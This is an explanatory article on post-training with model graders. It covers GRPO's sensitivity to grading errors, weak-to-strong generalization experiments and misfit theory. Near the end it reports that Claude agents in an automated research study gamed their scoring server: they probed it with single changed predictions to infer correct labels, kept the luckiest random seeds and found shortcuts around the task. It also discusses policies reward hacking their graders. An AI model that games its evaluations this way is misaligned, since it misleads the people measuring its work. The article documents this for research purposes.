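# Training a reasoning model on another model's labels and scores: noise, ceilings and whether the policy can exceed its grader

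## What does it mean for one model to grade another model's training?

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and, if it is to be a reasoning model, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. Post-training requires some signal of which answers are good. Human contractors used to supply most of that signal by writing example answers or ranking the model's attempts, but much of it now comes from other language models.

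The policy is the model being trained. The grader is the model or program that labels or scores the policy's answers; researchers also call it a verifier, a judge or a reward model, depending on how it works. Graders are used mostly in reinforcement learning, where the policy produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer or a marking scheme as a standard stage of post-training.

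A grader need not be a language model. Unit tests can grade code, and a short script can compare a number with an answer key. But a script that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and no script can tell whether a medical answer contains the right warning. Language models can handle both cases, but they make mistakes of their own. Any grader can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative), and replacing a script with a language model can make grading less accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

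### Labels, scores and rubric verdicts

The most direct thing a grader can supply is a label, meaning an answer or a worked solution for the policy to imitate. For one of the models behind *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA engineers started with 95,164 mathematics problems and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to generate solutions. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each solution with a reference answer, which is a trusted solution or answer key. The engineers kept only the 545,431 solutions that the second model judged correct.

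In scoring, the policy writes the answer and the grader returns a number. For example, the grading prompt in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) contains a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, with instructions to return 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. The reference answer makes grading much easier, since the grader mostly has to check whether the response matches it. Without it, the grader has to work out the right answer itself or, for open-ended requests, rely on what it has learned about human preferences.

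Many answers can't be marked right or wrong as a whole. A medical response, for example, may give the right diagnosis but leave out the follow-up. A grader can score such answers with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. It judges whether the response meets each criterion, then adds up the weights of those that are met. Rubrics have extended reinforcement learning to medicine, law and finance.

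### Why the grader may be weaker, or stronger

Often the grader is smaller or less capable than the policy, and the usual reason is cost. Reinforcement learning calls the grader on every response the policy samples. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 32 responses to each of 64 prompts, which makes 2,048 gradings for a single update of the policy. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, priced the grading of 1,000 medical tasks at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, and at $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small one whose weights anyone can download. If those prices carried over, 2,048 gradings would cost about $273 with Claude and 92 cents with Gemma, and a run may take hundreds of updates. (Claude was working under a more expensive protocol, with one criterion per call and more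 reasoning, but Plesner and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the price per token.)

Bhattarai and colleagues reduced the cost of grading by splitting the job between two models. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rubrics once, before training, and the cheaper GPT-OSS-20B graded at every step. Their policy had only 8 billion parameters, fewer than either model, so a cheap grader isn't always weaker than the policy it grades. Speed is another reason to use a cheaper grader, because the policy can't be updated until the grades arrive. In their setup, calls to the grader took up most of the running time.

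A laboratory training its most capable model has no stronger model of its own to use as a grader, and paying for someone else's gets expensive. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the cost of continually calling a closed outside model as a reason to let the policy write its own rubrics. Safety researchers care about training without a stronger grader because people who supervise systems more capable than themselves would face the same problem.

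The opposite arrangement, a stronger grader over a weaker policy, suits a developer who has a large model and wants a small one that is cheap to run. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba trained small models to match the probabilities that a larger Qwen3 model assigns to each token. These probabilities are an unusually detailed form of label, and training on them took a tenth of the computing time of the team's full post-training sequence. A stronger grader can also help guard against reward hacking, in which the policy exploits weaknesses in the grader and its score rises while quality does not. NVIDIA's engineers noticed that this happened more as their policies grew more capable, particularly when the grader was small, so in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* they built a new grader from the Ultra model itself.

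### One step of fine-tuning, one step of GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning is training on labels. Take a prompt $q$ and a label made up of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$. The training program feeds both to the policy, reads off the probability $\pi_\theta$ that the policy gives each token of the label after the ones before it, and computes a loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

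Training then shifts the policy's parameters $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss $L$, which makes the label more probable. This update does not depend on whether the label is true. If the grader calculates 17 × 6 as 112 instead of 102, the update still pushes the policy towards 112.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt (64 in the original work), and the grader gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$. The program converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the response stands above or below its own group:

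$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$. The update makes those tokens more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The training objective keeps the steps small by capping the gain from changing a token's probability in a single update and by penalizing the model for drifting far from its starting point.

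*DeepSeekMath* shows that fine-tuning and GRPO both multiply the gradient of a token's log-probability by a coefficient. In fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO it depends on the reward and can be negative. Fine-tuning trains the policy on text that somebody else wrote, whereas GRPO trains it on its own attempts. The grader in GRPO therefore only has to distinguish better attempts from worse ones, and never has to produce a solution.

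Suppose the policy answers a question four times, and the grader correctly scores the answers 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (These figures use the population standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the convention, and with the sample version they would be ±0.87.)

If the grader makes one false positive, on the third answer, the scores become 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The first three answers each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, so the single error changes the advantages of all four. The wrongly accepted answer goes from −1 to +0.58, and training now reinforces it as much as the two correct ones, whose advantages fall by over 40%. The remaining wrong answer is penalized more heavily than before, though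 the answer itself is the same. If the grader instead makes a false negative on the second answer, the scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first answer then gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so training pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters most for lopsided groups. When nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, the deviation is small and the advantages are large, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If all four answers to a hard question are wrong, a perfect grader would give each a 0, so none would score above the mean and the policy would learn nothing from them. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a paper from the shopping company Shopee, treats groups with identical scores as wasted computation and describes them as common early in training, when the policy is weak,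 and late in training, when it is strong. But if the grader mistakenly gives one of the four wrong answers a 1, that answer receives an advantage of +1.73, and the entire update from the group comes from the grading error.

### How a rubric becomes a score

For a rubric, Plesner and colleagues follow the convention of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, which is negative for things a response should not do. The grader returns a verdict $v_j$, 1 if the response meets the description and 0 if it does not, and the score is the weighted sum divided by the total positive weight:

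$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the person to seek emergency care and 3 for asking what medicines they take, and deduct 2 for naming a drug dose without that information. A response that sends the person to hospital, never asks about medicines and suggests a dose anyway earns a reward of (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. If the grader wrongly credits the response with asking about medicines, that one mistake in three verdicts doubles the reward to (5 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.75.

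GRPO can make this worse. If four responses all deserve 0.375 and the grader gives one of them 0.75, that response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A false positive among four wrong answers produces the same advantages. The size of the mistake doesn't matter because, in a group that is otherwise tied, GRPO rescales any single error to the same magnitude.

Longer rubrics offer some protection against noise. Bhattarai and colleagues, whose rubrics have five to ten criteria, show that if the criteria have independent errors and equal weights, the noise variance of the total score is inversely proportional to the number of criteria. They add that systematic or correlated errors do not average out.

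### Who grades whom in practice

Model grading goes back at least to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The published cases include graders larger than the model they train and graders smaller than it. The table gives both total and active parameter counts for models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

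| Policy | Grader | What the grader supplied |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | Reward model, 6 billion | A score learned from human rankings |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, 235 billion (22 billion active) | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 72 billion | A score against a reference answer |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion (3 billion active) | Retrained Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, 235 billion (22 billion active) | Helpfulness scores and a ranking for pairs of responses |
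| Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120 billion (12 billion active) | Retrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion (55 billion active) | The mean of its scores on separate rubrics |

OpenAI used a small reward model because it saved a lot of computation and because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. OpenAI had trained the 6-billion-parameter grader on rankings by human contractors, so every score reflected some of their judgement as well as the model's own ability.

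Size is only a rough guide to which model is stronger. Qwen3's grader has fewer total parameters than the flagship policy but activates over three times as many per token, yet it is older and probably weaker. Before post-training, the flagship's base model outscores the grader's 72-billion-parameter base model on every benchmark in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, including the MATH problem set (71.8 to 62.1). The team gave the grader a reference answer for each question, which reduces the knowledge it needs.

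The two NVIDIA policies had much larger graders. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a Qwen model with GRPO to compare pairs of responses. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it used a new variant of the Ultra-based grader to train a chat specialist, then trained the final Super model to match that specialist and several others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked answers in mathematics and science. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, Super had a win rate of 52.7%, compared with 34.3% for Ultra, the model its chat grader came from. This is suggestive at most, since Super had other teachers and the grader had extra training in judging. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a policy can't be better than the model that grades it.

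Before choosing a grader, a developer would mainly want to know whether its ability caps the policy's, and under what conditions. When the policy imitates a weak grader's labels, experimenters measure the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the grader and a student trained on correct labels that a student trained on the weak labels closes. When the grader scores the policy's responses, much depends on how well it separates right responses from wrong ones, which theorists summarise as $J$, one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. Neither number measures whether the grader's errors are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce. A developer needs to know that too, because random errors may only slow training, while the policy may learn to produce the patterned ones.

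## How much does a larger model gain from a smaller model's labels?

Most research on this question starts from experiments at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones. The large models almost always outperformed their supervisors, though the size of the gain varied greatly between tasks. The small model stood in for a person supervising a more capable system, and the team acknowledged where that analogy fails.

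The design has three steps. The researchers split a dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the correct labels for the first half. The supervisor then labelled the second half, and the researchers fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. That last result is the strong ceiling, and the performance gap recovered is

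$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

One of the paper's side experiments, on image classifiers, gives a simple example. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, was 56.6% accurate on a standard set of photographs. A much stronger vision model reached 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after learning from correct ones. It gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was 41.5%. A less capable vision model reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, which gave it a higher PGR of 57.8%. PGR measures the share of each student's possible gain that the weak labels produced, so a developer who wants the most accurate model would still pick the first one.

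### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which share an architecture and pretraining data but span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. In the most unequal pairing, a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 labelled data for GPT-4.

The researchers made the language tasks by converting 22 public datasets, on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. The students recovered more than 20% of the gap on these tasks even when the supervisor had many orders of magnitude less compute. PGR rose as either model got bigger, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

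In the chess puzzles, a model reads the moves of a game so far and has to give the best next one. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when the two models were close in size. For any given supervisor, a larger student recovered less of its gap, the opposite of the pattern in the language tasks. The models had seen plenty of chess in pretraining, and some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

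For reward modelling, the team used the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The model sees two responses to the same conversation and predicts which one a human rater preferred. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even for models fairly close in size. This task is the closest of the three to grading, and the result suggests that a developer can't get a much better grader just by fine-tuning a large model on a small model's preferences. Burns and colleagues leave open why PGR was so much lower on this task than on the language tasks.

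The student seems to have had most of the ability already, at least on the language tasks. For the largest students, a prompt with five weakly labelled examples and no fine-tuning worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. Five examples can't teach a model much about ethics or commonsense reasoning, so they probably mainly showed it which task to do.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

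Fine-tuning also trains the student to reproduce its supervisor's wrong labels. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would make all the same mistakes as its supervisor, and PGR would be zero. Any gain therefore depends on the student not fitting its labels completely.

Burns and colleagues found that students could overfit to their supervisor's labels even within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the epoch ended. The student had seen each example at most once by then, so it was presumably learning the general pattern of the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that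 moment requires correct labels, which wouldn't be available in practice.

The team also measured agreement, meaning how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer to a test question. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the student shared some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, the supervisor's correct answers can account for at most 70 points of agreement. At least 10 points must therefore be shared mistakes, which is a third of all the mistakes the supervisor made.

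Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, and they had trained all the students to imitate those labels. They tentatively suggest that a pretrained model has trouble reproducing a smaller model's errors, at least from a limited amount of data.

To test whether the kind of label error matters as well as the number of errors, researchers created artificial labels. In one experiment, they flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched that of a weak model. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels themselves. In another, they built supervisors that used only some of the student's internal features, so that the student could easily reproduce their mistakes. These students barely improved on their supervisors, even though the labels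 were as accurate as in the first experiment.

The most extreme version made copying trivial. The researchers added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's verdict, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR dropped from around 20% to 0.2%. A student can evidently see past a supervisor's mistakes when they look like noise to it, but not when it has an easy way to predict them. (Theorists have since derived conditions under which a student should improve on its supervisor.)

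### Confidence loss and bootstrapping

The first remedy that Burns and colleagues tried was to let the student disagree with its labels. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the student gives to "yes", $f_w$ is the supervisor's probability, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between a prediction and its target. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students, so the student learns the task from the weak labels before it starts training on its own rounded predictions.

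Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the two terms are equivalent to a single target of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's probability falls only slightly and its answer is still "yes".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the students repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed more with the correct answers than with the labels it had trained on.

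But the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it had little effect or did harm when the two models were close in ability. That makes sense, because a student whose first guesses are poor will only become more confident in them. The loss also failed on some datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The rounding step requires a rough estimate of how common each answer is (the team set the cutoff so that half of each batch rounded up), so the method only suits tasks with a few possible answers, which rules out choosing a chess move.

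For chess, the team used bootstrapping, which replaces one big jump in model size with several small ones. The weak supervisor labels puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. The team used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy levelled off as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. In preliminary tests, however, the gains on the language tasks were small and reward modelling didn't improve. Smaller steps help when a wide gap lowers PGR, which it didn't in those two settings.

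Neither method did much for reward modelling, where the best result came from more pretraining. Before training the student on weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the preference data, without showing it which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Stopping training at the ideal point as well brought PGR to 30–40%, though finding that point again requires correct labels. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may have helped the student a little.

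The team also tried keeping only the 5–20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when around 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not once 70–80% were.

### EleutherAI's follow-up

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, the supervisor and both versions of the large model were already almost perfect. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models or on the supervisor and student coming from the same family.

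The remedies held up less well. Adding the confidence loss beat ordinary fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135 and 0.079 on two tests). Both tests account for the size of each difference, so the shortfalls on the other five datasets must have been fairly large compared with the gains on the 16. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at about this gap in model size, so the result doesn't contradict the big improvement they found with GPT-4.

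EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, in two rounds. Neither this nor two other changes to the loss brought consistent improvement. It then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the student's internal activations. Replacing the weak labels with the probes' predictions did worse overall than keeping the original labels, as did dropping the 10% of examples on which a probe disagreed most strongly with the supervisor.

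Based on these results, EleutherAI suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the student can do on these tasks. If so, the remaining gap between the student and the strong ceiling would consist of new things the large model learns from correct labels. The experiments don't test this, but they make it look unlikely that a simple adjustment will close the gap at this scale.

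### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Burns and colleagues tested each student on the same kind of data it had trained on. In real use, a grader will be given prompts and responses unlike those in its training set. So in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on both that dataset and others.

The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with Llama 1B supervising Llama 8B and Qwen3 1.7B supervising Qwen3 8B. The supervisor learned from the original labels for half of the training data, then relabelled the other half for the student. The original labels are correct only in a loose sense, because preferences are partly a matter of taste and, in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the labels came from GPT-4.

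The student beat its supervisor on the dataset it had trained on in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and model pair. It did worse in the other three, all with Qwen. On HelpSteer3, for instance, the Qwen supervisor scored 75.7% and its student 72.7%. Burns and colleagues had seen almost no students do worse than their supervisors.

The gains are hard to compare with the 10% in the OpenAI experiments, because PGR can be extreme when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. PGR divides the student's gain over its supervisor by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97% and the strong ceiling 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points. A student trained with the confidence loss scored 89.20%, so a gain of only 1.23 points produced a PGR of 1,537.5%.

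Raw accuracies are more informative. The table gives them for the Llama models that trained on HelpSteer3.

| Test data | Weak supervisor | Student with weak labels | Strong model with correct HelpSteer3 labels | Strong model with correct labels from the test dataset's own training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
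| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |

On HelpSteer3, the student recovered 32% of the gap. On Anthropic Helpful, another set of human preferences, it still beat its supervisor, but its accuracy was 54.4%, only slightly above chance and about 18 points below that of a strong model trained directly on Anthropic Helpful.

The weak labels account for only part of that shortfall. A strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels also scored almost 12 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than the one trained on that dataset. Averaged over all the tests on unfamiliar datasets, the students were 6.37 points behind, and 1.15 of those points came from the weak labels. Most of the gap came from learning preferences from a single dataset. Developers need to know about it because a good score on familiar data would have hidden it.

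The confidence loss made little difference on average. Students trained with it ended 1.56 points from the ceiling on familiar data, compared with 1.01 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 6.27 points on unfamiliar data, compared with 6.37. In individual cases it could help or hurt considerably. When Llama was trained on HelpSteer3, the confidence loss lowered the student's accuracy below its supervisor's on that dataset but raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to 61.0%.

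Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset was overwriting general features the student had learned in pretraining. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student when its internal activations drift too far from the copy's. This makes training about 14% longer. With ANCHOR, the average shortfall on unfamiliar data fell to 5.45 points, only 0.23 of which was due to weak labels, and on familiar data the students did slightly better than the strong ceiling. But the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its supervisor's 59.4%.

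These accuracies were measured on stored pairs of responses, and no policy was optimized to score highly on the reward models. Le and colleagues did one small test of practical use, in which each reward model picked the best of four responses from UltraFeedback. The HelpSteer3 student picked correctly 48.9% of the time with ANCHOR and 45.2% without it.

### Claude agents search for better methods

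In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reported a much larger improvement, after Wen, Qiu and colleagues handed the whole problem to AI agents. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was again to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The training data came from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor, and the test data also included two benchmarks from other sources.

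To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a vague direction to explore, such as reweighting the data. They could train models, share findings on a forum and copy one another's code. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, they reached a PGR of 97%. This cost about $18,000.

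The separate starting points mattered. Without them, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, notes that they still reached almost three times the human PGR. (Anthropic later turned such agents to ten known alignment failures, where their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers.)

Some of the agents' methods were very simple. One trained the student for two epochs on the half of the data the supervisor was most confident about, then for three more epochs on all of it at half the learning rate. This recovered 68% of the gap. One of the methods the two researchers had tuned by hand also trained on confident labels, so it's surprising that such a small change helped so much. *Trust Functions* (2026) also chooses which labels to trust. It trains a separate filter to predict which weak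 labels are reliable and gives the student only the most trustworthy ones.

A more elaborate method, EM Posterior, reached 78%. It treats the supervisor as an unreliable witness and estimates how unreliable it is on each kind of example:

1. Before any training, the program asks the strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders of the two responses. It averages the results into a first estimate, and notes how much they vary.
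2. It then fits a statistical model of the supervisor's error rates. These can depend on how confident the supervisor is, how steady the strong model's answers are and whether the two models agree. The fit needs no correct labels.
3. Bayes' rule combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's first estimate, to give a probability that each response is the better one.
4. The strong model trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions then replace its earlier ones and the program repeats the estimation, for two rounds in all.

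Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor's label favours B. If the supervisor picks the better response only 60% of the time on pairs like this one, the probability for A is (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%, so the label lowers it only slightly. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives A only 17%, so B is now more likely to be better. The confidence loss also combines the two models' predictions, but it uses the same weights for every example in a batch, while EM Posterior sets them separately for each example.

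The 97% is probably somewhat inflated because the agents could submit unlimited predictions, so the test set served as a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the inflation would have to be very large to explain the rise from 23%. EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary fine-tuning already brings out nearly everything was about other tasks, and it doesn't seem to hold for chat preferences.

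A better test is whether the methods work on new problems. Wen and colleagues applied two of the strongest to judging whether solutions in mathematics and code were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The better method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code, which was still double the human baseline. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much poorer for code.

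The researchers had kept mathematics and code out of the agents' main search because the agents kept finding ways to do well on those tasks without learning anything from the supervisor. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose it. In code, agents wrote unit tests and ran the solutions, or worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. Some agents exploited the scoring by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing from the change in PGR which answer was correct. Others tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they found, but they hadn't foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for the whole search.

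Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and a set of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the first step of the method, where the base model's preferences between two responses were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. They had asked the model only for a single-token choice between A and B. They think letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal, but they haven't tried it.

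## Why can a student beat its teacher, and what limits the gain?

Suppose a teacher, the usual term in theory for the weak supervisor, answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and makes its mistakes at random. The student can recognise groups of 11 similar questions that share a correct answer. If it gives each group the teacher's majority label, it is wrong only when the teacher mislabels at least six of the 11, so it is right about 92% of the time, even though the teacher is its only source of answers.

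Now suppose the teacher always gets the same 30% of question types wrong, such as questions with a double negative, and always gets the rest right. The 11 labels in a group then always agree, so pooling them leaves the student at 70%. The OpenAI experiments with artificial labels produced the same contrast.

Training a neural network has an effect similar to taking a vote. A network tends to give similar answers to inputs that it represents in similar ways, so when their labels conflict, its answer tends to fall between them. The student's gain therefore depends on which questions it represents similarly and on what prevents it from memorizing the teacher's individual mistakes. Theorists have studied several constraints that could prevent this, including a limited set of functions the student can learn, a short training run and a shortage of labels.

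### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student with a limited choice of functions. They defined the distance between two predictors as their average squared difference, $d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]$, and proved that

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

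The last term, the misfit, measures how much the student still differs from the teacher's labels after training on them. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22.

Pooling, where the student has to give similar questions the same value, is a special case. Suppose the correct value for ten similar questions is 1, and the teacher labels seven of them 1 and three of them 0. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.30. The student will choose the average label, 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Its misfit, the mean squared difference between its value and the teacher's labels, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The student's error is therefore the teacher's error minus the misfit, 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. If the teacher had labelled all ten questions 0, the student would have matched the labels perfectly, so its misfit would have been zero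 and it would not have improved on the teacher.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the function in the student's set that lies closest to the teacher. If the set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and also contains the truth, then the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

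The theorem assumes squared loss, a convex set that contains the truth, and a student that finds the best fit over all possible inputs. The set is convex if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer and leaves the model's other features frozen. A second version of the theorem lets the student's best function miss the truth by a squared distance $\varepsilon$ and lets the student learn from only $n$ labels. It adds error terms that shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$, which is slow. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1, already more than the 0.08 gain in the example, and 10,000 labels also make $n^{-1/4}$ equal to 0.1. (The theorem multiplies both by constants that it doesn't specify.)

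In experiments with synthetic data and with predictions of molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit. The error terms were still noticeable on one molecular dataset, where Charikar and colleagues trained the same student on labels from eight teachers. Each resulting student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than its teacher's error minus the misfit. The student with the lowest teacher error minus misfit still performed best. This has limited use as a rule for choosing between students, because measuring the teacher's error requires correct labels, and those can be used to test the students directly.

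A large misfit indicates a gain in accuracy only if the student has better features than the teacher. When the researchers had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy instead. The larger model wasn't always the better one. With little pretraining data, an eight-layer network learned worse features than a two-layer one.

### Classification

The OpenAI language tasks were classification, which this theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under the extended theorem, the student's cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is lower than the teacher's by at least the KL divergence between the two models' predictions.

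The theorem requires two changes to standard training. First, the student and teacher must swap places in the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Second, the student must be a mixture of $k$ classifiers, because the proof needs a convex set and the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. The mixture adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows, and about 100 classifiers were enough in the experiments. Because of these requirements, the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. It also doesn't guarantee more correct answers, since a classifier can lower its cross-entropy just by being less confident when it is wrong.

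*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard order, but its version of the misfit bound needs an extra condition that can fail. The paper also proves that a classifier's error can be higher or lower than its teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Ordinary training reduces that disagreement, which leaves less room for improvement. The paper tests this with small reward models for harmlessness. Training for three epochs instead of one lowered the students' accuracy, and GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than its teacher, the much smaller GPT-2-Base.

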